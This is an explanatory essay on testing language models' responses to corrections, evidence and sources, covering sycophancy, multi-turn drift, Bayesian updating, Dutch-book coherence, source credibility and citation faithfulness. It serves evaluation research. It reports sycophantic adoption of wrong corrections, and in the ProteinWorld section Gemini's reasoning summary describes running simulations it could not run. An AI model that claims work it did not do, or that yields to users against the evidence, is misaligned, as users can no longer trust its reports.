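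Scoring refusals is harder in ordinary conversation, where a model may thank the user for spotting a mistake and then repeat its original claim. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) criticises earlier studies for giving each reply a single label, such as agreeing or pushing back, and labels individual phrases instead. A tester should at least record the model's tone separately from its final answer.

### Why a retry is a necessary control

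Tests of corrections need a repeated-question control, as invariance tests and hint tests do. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt, and a tester challenges only its wrong answers, about half of its new answers will be correct regardless of the challenge's content.

A prompt to reconsider can also improve accuracy without containing any correction. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had small Qwen 2.5 models solve maths problems, then ran them again with an added line that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent over 320,000 pairs of attempts. Only the second attempt was right in 50,574 pairs, and only the first was right in 23,500.

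If the second attempt had been an ordinary retry, about equal numbers of answers should have changed in each direction, so the added line seems to have helped. But about 23 per cent of right answers became wrong, the same rate at which wrong answers became right. Accuracy rose because two-thirds of the answers were wrong to start with. At the same rates, a model that began with 90 per cent accuracy would fall to about 72 per cent.

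A test of corrections therefore needs two comparisons, one with a plain retry and one with a prompt to reconsider that doesn't specify what is wrong. Only improvement beyond what the prompt to reconsider produces counts as an effect of the correction.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used a control like this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had given the same answer, the opposite answer, or an undisclosed answer. The prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". When the prompt showed neither model's answer, any change came only from trying again with a slightly different prompt.

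Showing Gemma its first answer reduced how often it changed that answer from 32.5 to 13.1 per cent overall, and from 85.0 to 39.2 per cent when the other model disagreed. Gemma wasn't simply copying the visible answer, because when the experimenters replaced that answer with a wrong one in an easier task, Gemma usually changed it.

Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. With its own answer hidden, it lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as the other model's stated accuracy justified. Even when that stated accuracy was 50 per cent, which is chance on a question with two options, Gemma switched answers more often than not unless its confidence in its first answer was above about 77 per cent. GPT-4o had the same two biases, so a model can look stubborn or sycophantic depending on whether it can see its earlier answer, as it can in an ordinary chat.

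### What happens in later turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), a simulated user gives a model the details of a task a little at a time. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later explains that Jay needs 60 snowballs, can make 20 an hour, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting. A model that has already answered three hours has to change its answer to five when the user mentions the melting.

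Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the models scored 39 per cent lower when the instructions were spread over several messages than when they received them all at once. When a single message listed all the separate details, the models kept 95 per cent of their original scores, so splitting up the instructions did little harm by itself. The models could often still do the tasks in the longer conversations, but far less reliably. Their best attempts at each task got only 16 per cent worse, while the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

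Repeating the details helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 with the details spread over the conversation, and 76.6 when a final message repeated them all. It scored 90.9 when it received a similar list at the start of a new session. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation seems to have lowered its score by about 14 points. Laban and Hayashi found that models relied too heavily on their own earlier wrong answers, which *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) calls contextual inertia. Someone who wants a model to keep using a correction may therefore do better to start a new session with the corrected facts.

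Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reply in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are able to do these tasks, and that the loss comes from a mismatch between what users intend and how models interpret it. They report a method that greatly reduces the loss. The small fall in the models' best scores fits their explanation. If so, the problem is one of performance rather than competence, though users' corrections still get lost.

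Newer models also make runs of mistakes. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark based on real patients' questions, GPT-5 was wrong 38.6 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3 per cent after a right one. But some patients' problems are harder than others, which would produce runs of mistakes even if no answer affected the next. Researchers could measure how much of the difference comes from the earlier mistake by replacing a wrong answer in the transcript with a right one and asking the same next question.

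Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, studied whether models go back to instructions that a user has withdrawn. In one case, a user asks a coding assistant to add a function called audit_log to every program and later cancels the request. The assistant sometimes keeps adding the function, occasionally next to a comment saying that the function has been removed. A small Qwen model followed the withdrawn request about 1 per cent of the time when the conversation contained two such requests, and 40 per cent of the time when it contained eight. The two stronger models in the study never followed a withdrawn request. The relapses began as soon as the user withdrew the request and didn't become more common as the conversation went on, which suggests that the number of competing instructions matters more than the time since the withdrawal.

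Reminders had mixed effects. In Zhu's experiment, a one-sentence note that the request no longer applied reduced relapses. But when Varshney and Yadav put a full list of withdrawn rules in every prompt, marked as rules not to follow, Llama 3.1 8B followed 38 per cent of the withdrawn rules, compared with 13 per cent without the list. Repeatedly mentioning an old mistake might also lead a model to repeat it.

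*SecondChance* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether a correction lasts, though it tests agents, which are models that act through software tools. On three sets of tasks, agents later undid 13 of 84, 4 of 58, and 1 of 26 of their own corrections. In another experiment, the test software made the correction, and 17 of 180 runs still ended with the correction undone.

No 2026 study seems to have measured how often models return to a corrected factual error after many turns of ordinary conversation. A tester could measure this fairly simply by correcting a mistake, adding one, ten or fifty unrelated turns, and then asking for both the corrected fact and something that follows from it. The whole conversation would have to fit within the model's context window, since otherwise the correction might have dropped out. Some conversations should contain no correction, to show how often the model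 makes the original mistake anyway.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

When a later answer reveals a mistake, the model may have to work out which earlier turn caused it. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) built a separate program called Loci to do this. They tested it mainly on games of twenty questions, in which a misunderstood reply can make the model rule out the right answer.

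Suppose the model has recorded that an animal flies, lays eggs and eats fish. It guesses a puffin, and the user says no. Three candidates remain, and each conflicts with the record. A penguin doesn't fly, a seal neither flies nor lays eggs, and a fruit bat neither lays eggs nor eats fish. If each entry has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the penguin gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, because only one entry would have to be wrong. The seal and the fruit bat each require two wrong entries, so they each get 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. This simple version treats all misunderstandings as equally likely. The penguin and the seal have 91 per cent of the total weight, so there is a 91 per cent chance that "flies" is wrong. The chance is 18 per cent for "lays eggs" and 9 per cent for "eats fish". Loci then keeps the most doubtful entry, checks it with the user or deletes it, depending on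 how likely it is to be wrong.

Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B conversed freely, with one playing the user. Conversations using Loci reached the right answer in 46 to 79 per cent fewer extra turns than those using the best alternative. Loci needed about 8 turns on average, compared with 42 for starting again from scratch. Recovery took longer than with Loci when Llama had to pick out the faulty entries itself. Morosini and colleagues suggest that whatever caused the original misunderstanding may also affect the model's attempt to diagnose it.

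These results come from a small model and a separate program that keeps track of the possibilities, so they are evidence about the two combined. They also suggest that a model agreeing it made a mistake is weak evidence that it can find the mistake. A good test would ask the model to identify the faulty turn and include some conversations without a fault.

### Politeness, firmness and truth

Developers train models partly on people's ratings, which can reward agreeing with the user, but they can also train a model to stand its ground. A sceptic may therefore say that a model's stability under challenge is just trained behaviour and has nothing to do with truth. That is a good objection if the only evidence is how often the model keeps its right answers, because a model that holds firm whether or not it is right can keep 99 per cent of them, and so can a model that distinguishes right answers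 from wrong ones.

The objection is much weaker against a high d′. Training a model to be polite makes it adopt more corrections, both right and wrong, and training it to be firm makes it adopt fewer, but neither helps it distinguish right corrections from wrong ones. A model that adopts 90 per cent of right corrections and 20 per cent of wrong ones must be responding to something that differs between the two kinds.

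A model can still get a high d′ from wording alone if right corrections come with explanations and wrong ones are bare suggestions. A tester should use the same sentence for both and change only the claim. The wrong claims should also be plausible, because a model that has just worked out that a boy has four apples can easily reject a suggestion that he has 36.

Some evidence suggests that models reach sycophantic answers differently from correct ones. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined the sentences in a model's chain of thought that most influenced its answer. Those behind sycophantic answers mentioned the user and the answer choices more often, while those behind correct answers used more terms from the subject. A detector distinguished the two kinds of sentence with 74 to 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model's written steps may not reflect how it reached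 its answer, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment showing a difference in which corrections a model adopts.

Persistence is especially open to the sceptic's explanation, because a model that adopts every correction may also keep every correction until someone challenges it again. A tester should therefore follow up both the wrong and the right corrections that a model adopts. Suppose a model has agreed that Auckland is the capital of New Zealand, and the user later asks which city the country's parliament meets in. If the model merely complies, it may answer Auckland to stay consistent, but if it tracks the truth, it should answer Wellington and withdraw its earlier agreement.

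## Changing a view when evidence is cited

When a user corrects a model without giving a reason, a tester can check little more than whether the model accepts right corrections and rejects wrong ones. If the user cites a trial, an official record or a news report, the tester can also check whether the model's belief moves in the right direction, by an amount that fits the strength of the evidence, and because of what the source says. A model that changes its answer whenever someone pastes in a link will sometimes move in the right direction by luck.

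### How far a belief should move

Bayes' rule, which is where the likelihood ratio comes from, determines the right amount. For a claim *H* and evidence *E*,

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) P(not *H*)],

where P(*H* | *E*) means the probability of the claim given the evidence.

Suppose a model gives a claim a prior probability of 0.6, then reads the result of a test that comes out positive for 80 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. Among 100 such claims, 60 are true and produce 48 positive results, while the 40 false ones produce 12. Since 48 of the 60 positive results belong to true claims, a positive result should raise the model's probability to 0.8. Since 12 of the 40 negative results belong to true claims, a negative result should lower it to 0.3. This updated probability is called the posterior.

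Before the test result is known, the model should assign probability 0.6 to a positive and 0.4 to a negative. The weighted average of its two possible later probabilities is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as its current probability. This equality, called the martingale property, holds for any test. If the average were higher than the current probability, there would already be a reason to raise the current one.

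### Bets that lose whatever happens

Anyone who gives a claim a 50 per cent chance should accept 50 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50 per cent chance that a Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election, and a 55 per cent chance that someone who is not a Democrat will. A buyer who paid those prices for both tickets would spend $1.05 and collect $1, whoever won. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Stated probabilities allow a Dutch book exactly when they break the laws of probability, so a tester can look for one without knowing who will win the election.

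*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on 30 scenarios. Ten paired a question with its opposite, ten raised a threshold in steps, and ten worded one question in two ways. In a threshold scenario, Gemini gave a 60 per cent chance that Russia would control at least 70 per cent of Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80 per cent chance that it would control at least 75 per cent, although the second outcome implies the first. For nearly every combination of model and rule, the model's answers in separate chats allowed a bet it was certain to lose in more than half of the scenarios. When the models answered the related questions in one chat, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

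The result for separate chats probably overstates the incoherence. Any difference counted as incoherent, however small, and Filbry and colleagues don't describe repeating the same question as a control, so random variation alone might produce answers of 50 and 55 per cent. Some pairs also weren't exact opposites. One pair asked whether Elon Musk would be removed as chief executive of Tesla and whether he would still hold the job, but he could also resign.

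The single-chat result is weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that has just written 0.35 only has to subtract it from 1. The test also checks only whether beliefs held at the same time are coherent, so a model could pass it and still respond badly to evidence.

### Comparing with a calculated answer

To check whether a belief moved by the right amount, a tester has to know how far it should have moved. Filbry and colleagues therefore built ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds whose proteins, properties and laboratory tests could not have appeared in any model's training data. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and the exact spread of each property in each protein. The model then receives test results and must state how probable each protein is.

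In one example, four proteins start out equally likely, and a test gives a reading of −1.47. The average reading is −0.78 for the protein Xylocorein and 0.94 for Nebulase, and the other two practically never produce a reading so low. The bell curves in the prompt make this reading about 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, so the correct probabilities are 0.967 and 0.033. With its reasoning mode off, Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357, which correctly favors Xylocorein but by a ratio of only 1.8. With reasoning on, it gave the correct probabilities.

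Filbry and colleagues measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up, over all the proteins,

correct probability × log(correct probability / model's probability).

The measure is 0 for a perfect answer and about 0.32 for Gemma's answer without reasoning. It becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to something that may well be true. This is appropriate because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

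The main test used five worlds with eight proteins and six laboratory tests each, and every protein was the hidden answer once. Without reasoning, all five models made large errors after a few results. In a comparison where the models also chose which tests to run, they gave the hidden protein a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own tests. Three of the models also had a reasoning mode, which brought their error close to zero however many results they had seen. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors and answers that were cut off at the length limit. Models that had already found the right answer often used thousands of tokens checking it again.

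A harder version has no exact formula, so the answer has to come from simulation. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities for four proteins after two test results. The errors in the last column are calculated from the rounded figures.

| | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 | 0 |
| Reasoning only | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 | 1.1 |
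| Reasoning, with an instruction not to simulate | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning and code | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 | about 0 |

With reasoning only, Gemini set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation. The summary of its reasoning then describes drawing random samples and reports the results, although Gemini had no way to run code. Gemma, also limited to reasoning, noted that it couldn't run code and tried to approximate. With a code tool, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million samples. The good result on the hard version is therefore a result for the model and tool together, unlike the good results on the simple version, which models achieved without tools.

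Filbry and colleagues also used the game of twenty questions, where nobody knows the correct probabilities, so they calculated the expected answers from the model's own judgements. Suppose the model, taking one question at a time, gives an otter a 0.9 chance of swimming and a 0.8 chance of living in rivers, and gives a seal 0.9 and 0.1. If the answer to both questions is yes, multiplying the chances gives 0.72 for the otter and 0.09 for the seal. If these are the only candidates, the model should give the otter 89 per cent when it considers both answers together. Without reasoning, models soon became inconsistent with their own judgements. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This test needs no answer key, but it checks only consistency, so a model that always treats penguins as able to fly will still pass.

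### Whether the starting view predicts the change

The martingale property provides a test that works on questions with no known answer. If a model's beliefs keep moving further in the direction they already leaned, something other than evidence is probably moving them.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for this in six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. As each model reasoned about a claim, GPT-4o read the text and scored from 0 to 1 how strongly it favoured the claim. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the changes:

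change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant + random error.

The slope *M* is the martingale score. If *M* is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 will move upward by 0.08 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.1.

With a chain of thought, *M* was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasts of events, 0.086 for decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper, and 0.103 for opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the average across all the experiments (0.072 with the instruction, 0.075 without). For the forecasts, a higher *M* was associated with less accurate predictions.

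Random errors in GPT-4o's scoring can't easily explain these results. If GPT-4o scores the starting belief too high by chance, the next score will tend to be lower, which lowers *M*. A likelier explanation is that a model has settled on its view before writing but states it cautiously at first and firmly at the end, so the text becomes more one-sided even though the view hasn't changed.

A good martingale score is also easy to get. A model whose confidence never changes scores exactly 0. So does one whose confidence rises by 0.1 every time, because the score is a slope, and adding a constant doesn't change a slope.

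When evidence comes from the real world, a model's average belief can change predictably even if it follows Bayes' rule perfectly, because the average in the rule uses the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the model in the first example gives 0.6 to a kind of claim that is true 90 per cent of the time. Positive results will then turn up 75 per cent of the time, and the model's average belief will rise to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675. The martingale test doesn't require the correct answers to individual questions, but when new evidence comes in, a predictable change can mean either bad updating or a badly calibrated starting view.

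### Drift in repeated answers and long games

A model's own earlier answers contain no new evidence about a question, so seeing them should not shift its beliefs on average. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled.

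The belief the model settled on was often worse than its ordinary answer. On a set of common-sense questions, the model was 50 per cent accurate with the long sequences, compared with 78 per cent when it answered once. Putting five separately generated answers into the prompt removed most of the drift and brought accuracy back to 78 per cent, but the model's average squared error was still 0.43, compared with 0.35 for a single ordinary answer. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the drift makes a model more consistent but does not ensure that it is well calibrated.

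Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tracked models' beliefs about an opponent's unknown type during games. If one type plays move A 80 per cent of the time and the other plays it 40 per cent of the time, each A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 20. The researchers used probes to read the beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B from their internal states just before each model chose its move. They then correlated the changes in belief with the changes that Bayes' rule requires.

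This correlation fell to less than half its starting value by round 10, and by turn 3 in a poker game and a word game with a hidden player. Llama's changes in belief were about the right size in early rounds but too small in later ones. Some of the decline may come from the probes, which could miss the difference between a nearly certain state and a certain one. But the decline is consistent with another of the study's findings, that the opponent's first and latest moves were easier to read from Llama's internal states than the middle ones.

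### Why the verdicts differ

These experiments seem to disagree about whether models update their beliefs properly, but they tested different things.

| | What comes between the two beliefs | Room to reason | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filbry and colleagues | Results with stated probabilities | None | Large errors |
| | Results with stated probabilities | Ample | Almost exact on the simple version |
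| Sobotka and colleagues | An opponent's moves | None before the belief is read | Good at first, then too little change |
| Kim, Lee and colleagues | The model's own answers | None | Drift, then stability |
| He and colleagues | Mostly the model's own reasoning | Ample | Movement towards the starting view |

In both the protein worlds and the games, models that have to answer immediately update poorly as evidence accumulates. The better results come from reasoning models that can write out the calculation. The models also differ in age, since Gemma 4 is from 2026 and GPT-4o from 2024.

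The contrast between the successes in ProteinWorld and the drift that He and colleagues found has a different explanation. In ProteinWorld, the prompt states how probable each result is for each protein, so the model only has to apply the formula. An argument on Reddit or a referee's report comes without such numbers, so the model mostly has to judge how strong the evidence is. The same model could apply the formula perfectly but judge the strength of evidence badly. One way to test this would be to describe a laboratory result in words, for instance as "unusually low for Nebulase", and let the model judge how strong that evidence is.

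### Four changes to a source

A tester can alter a source in four ways to check whether it changed a model's belief and whether the belief changed for the right reason. The figures continue the example in which the model starts at 0.6.

| Source in the prompt | Belief should be | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a positive result | 0.8 | May be ignoring evidence |
| The same report with the result reversed | 0.3 | May agree with any claim that comes with a source |
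| No source | 0.6 | Changes its answer on a mere retry |
| The positive report, from a laboratory known to invent results at random | 0.6 | Ignores the quality of the source |
| A report on an unrelated subject | 0.6 | Reacts to extra text |

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested most of these changes on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. The table gives the results for trivia questions.

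| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 84.6% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Supports the right answer | 92.2% | 87.9% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Reversed | 79.7% | 70.2% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Supporting, plus some reversed sentences | 92.5% | 86.9% | 92.6% | 95.5% |
| From another question | 69.0% | 69.8% | 87.8% | 93.5% |

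The clearest failure is that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell 15 points when it was given evidence from another question, which should have made no difference. GPT-4o's accuracy fell half a point, or one question in 200.

Kim, Kim and Thorne conclude that models' confidence doesn't consistently fall when they are shown evidence against the right answer. But they measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, while Bayes' rule concerns confidence in one particular claim. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 90 per cent, is shown a text saying the answer is Lyon, and then gives Lyon 90 per cent. Its probability for Paris has fallen to at most 10 per cent, but its recorded confidence is still 90 per cent. A tester should ask for the probability of the same claim before and after showing the model the evidence.

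### Who says it, and how often

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A page's relevance to the question swayed the models far more than its style did. Features that people often take as signs of care, such as scientific references, had little effect or made a page slightly less convincing. Relevance is useful, but a page can address a question directly and still be wrong.

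Later experiments keep the claim fixed and vary the source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and organisations. They first measured the probability each model assigned to each answer with no source, then attached an invented source to each fact and measured the change. They presented every pair in both orders. Eleven of the 13 models gave more weight to government agencies and newspapers than to named individuals and social media users. All 13 favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

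A model's statements about its sources are a poor substitute for this test. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer clearly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference. Whether that is a mistake depends on where the repetitions come from. If a question has two possible answers, and a newspaper is right 80 per cent of the time and social media users 60 per cent, the newspaper's report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and each user's has a ratio of 1.5. Four users who found out independently have a combined ratio of 1.5⁴, or about 5, so they should narrowly outweigh the newspaper. One user who posts four times still has a ratio of 1.5. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a control for this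 difference that keeps the author and the reported result the same and changes only whether the report passes on an old observation or adds a new one.

The same reasoning applies to sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributed the same false claim to the user, a neutral third party or a source that seemed credible. The credible source changed models' answers far more often than the user did. Some deference to users may therefore come from a general tendency to treat any claim in the prompt as evidence. This is reasonable if models weigh each claim by its source's reliability, so the experiment also included information about how often the source had been right before. On a question with two options, a source that is right half the time should have no influence.

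### When a document contradicts what the model learned

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search tool finds documents and puts them in the model's prompt. Sometimes a document contradicts what the model learned in training, and neither source should always be trusted over the other.

Suppose a document is 19 times as likely to make a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. If it says that the capital of Germany is Bonn, a model that was 99.9 per cent sure that it is Berlin should still be about 98 per cent sure after reading the document. If it names the new head of a company, and the model was only 60 per cent sure that the old one was still there, the model should drop to about 7 per cent. A fair test needs to include both false documents and true updates, and to measure how sure the model was beforehand. With only false documents, a model could score well by ignoring whatever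 it reads, and with only true updates, it could score well by believing all of it.

GPT-3.5's results in the study by Kim, Kim and Thorne roughly fit this pattern. On grade-school maths problems, it got 7.8 per cent right without help. When given reversed evidence, it got 2.3 per cent right, with 93.1 per cent confidence. On trivia, where it answered most questions correctly without help, it still got 70.2 per cent right when given reversed evidence. But the two sets of questions differ in other ways too, and 93.1 per cent confidence is far too high for unchecked working.

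### Citations that support and citations that cause

A model that answers from documents usually cites them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes between whether a cited document supports the answer and whether the answer depended on it. Suppose a document states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and a model cites it for that fact. The citation is correct, but the model may have drawn the answer from its training and then found a document that matched. In that case the document had no part in producing the answer, though readers tend to assume that the answer came from it.

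A reader can open a cited document to check whether it supports the answer, but checking whether the answer depended on it takes an experiment, as it does with a chain of thought. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, compared a model with three search agents that other developers had trained from it by rewarding right answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, the model had attached about one citation in seven after settling on its answer. None of the agents did better, and one did slightly worse. A developer who rewards only the answer does not reward the model for citing the document it used.

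Deleting a cited document doesn't reliably show whether the model used it, because the model may answer from the document the first time and give the same answer from memory the second. Invented facts avoid this problem because the model has no memory of them. If the document gives the height of a fictional tower as 212 metres, changing the height to 187 should change the answer of a model that uses the document to 187. Adding a second document that mentions the tower but not its height tests whether the model cites the right one.

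### A false premise and a forged source

Two cases challenge the criterion. In the first, a model reasons perfectly from a false premise. The premise is that a test comes out positive for 80 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, when the real figures are the other way round. After three independent positive results, Bayes' rule raises the model's probability for a claim from 60 to 97 per cent. With the real figures, it would fall to 7 per cent. The model still can't be led into bets that guarantee a loss, and it satisfies the martingale property under its own assumptions. Its answer also matches the calculated one if the tester calculates from the model's premises, as in the game of twenty questions.

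The model fails the criterion because it has moved in the wrong direction, but only someone who knows how the test really behaves can tell. Better updating makes this worse, because each new result takes the model further from the truth. A tester can check for this failure by showing the model how its sources' earlier claims turned out. A model that tracks truth should then revise its view of both the test and the claim.

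In the second case, a user cites a study that doesn't exist. A forged study is about as likely to support a false claim as a true one, so its likelihood ratio should be near 1, and the model rightly keeps its belief at 0.6. This looks like stubbornness on a test that counts only changes of answer. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) notes that research on updating has often treated a change of answer as the main result, and proposes looking at features such as the source's identity, its past reliability and whether its evidence is independent.

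A model that ignores every source would also stay at 0.6, so the forgery must be paired with a genuine study that makes the same claim in nearly the same words, which should move the model to 0.8. The forgery must also contain a detectable flaw, such as results dated before the experiment began. If nothing distinguishes the forgery from a genuine study, believing it is not an error in updating.

### From the source back to the fact

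Sensitivity requires a belief to change when the fact changes. If a model learns about the fact only from a source, the source has to depend on the fact and the belief has to depend on the source. Reversing the source's claim tests whether the belief depends on the source. A model that passes isn't merely affirming the most common claim in its training text. It also meets one requirement for live correction, because new information can still change its answer.

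Whether a source reflects the facts doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a model relies on a local newspaper for the library's hours. It will usually be right as long as the newspaper checks the hours every week. If the newspaper starts reprinting last year's hours, the model will be wrong whenever the hours have changed, even though it responds to the newspaper exactly as before. Tests set in invented worlds can't reveal this weakness when the prompt guarantees that the results are genuine.

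A harder test would make the model work out which source is reliable. The tester could provide two newspapers that print the library's opening hours, one accurate and one careless, along with the sign on the library door, and let the model compare them over many weeks as the hours change. Halfway through, the accurate newspaper would become careless and the careless one accurate, without any announcement. A model that had only learned to prefer one newspaper would keep making mistakes after the swap, while a model that tracks the hours should switch newspapers when the one it relies on conflicts with the sign.
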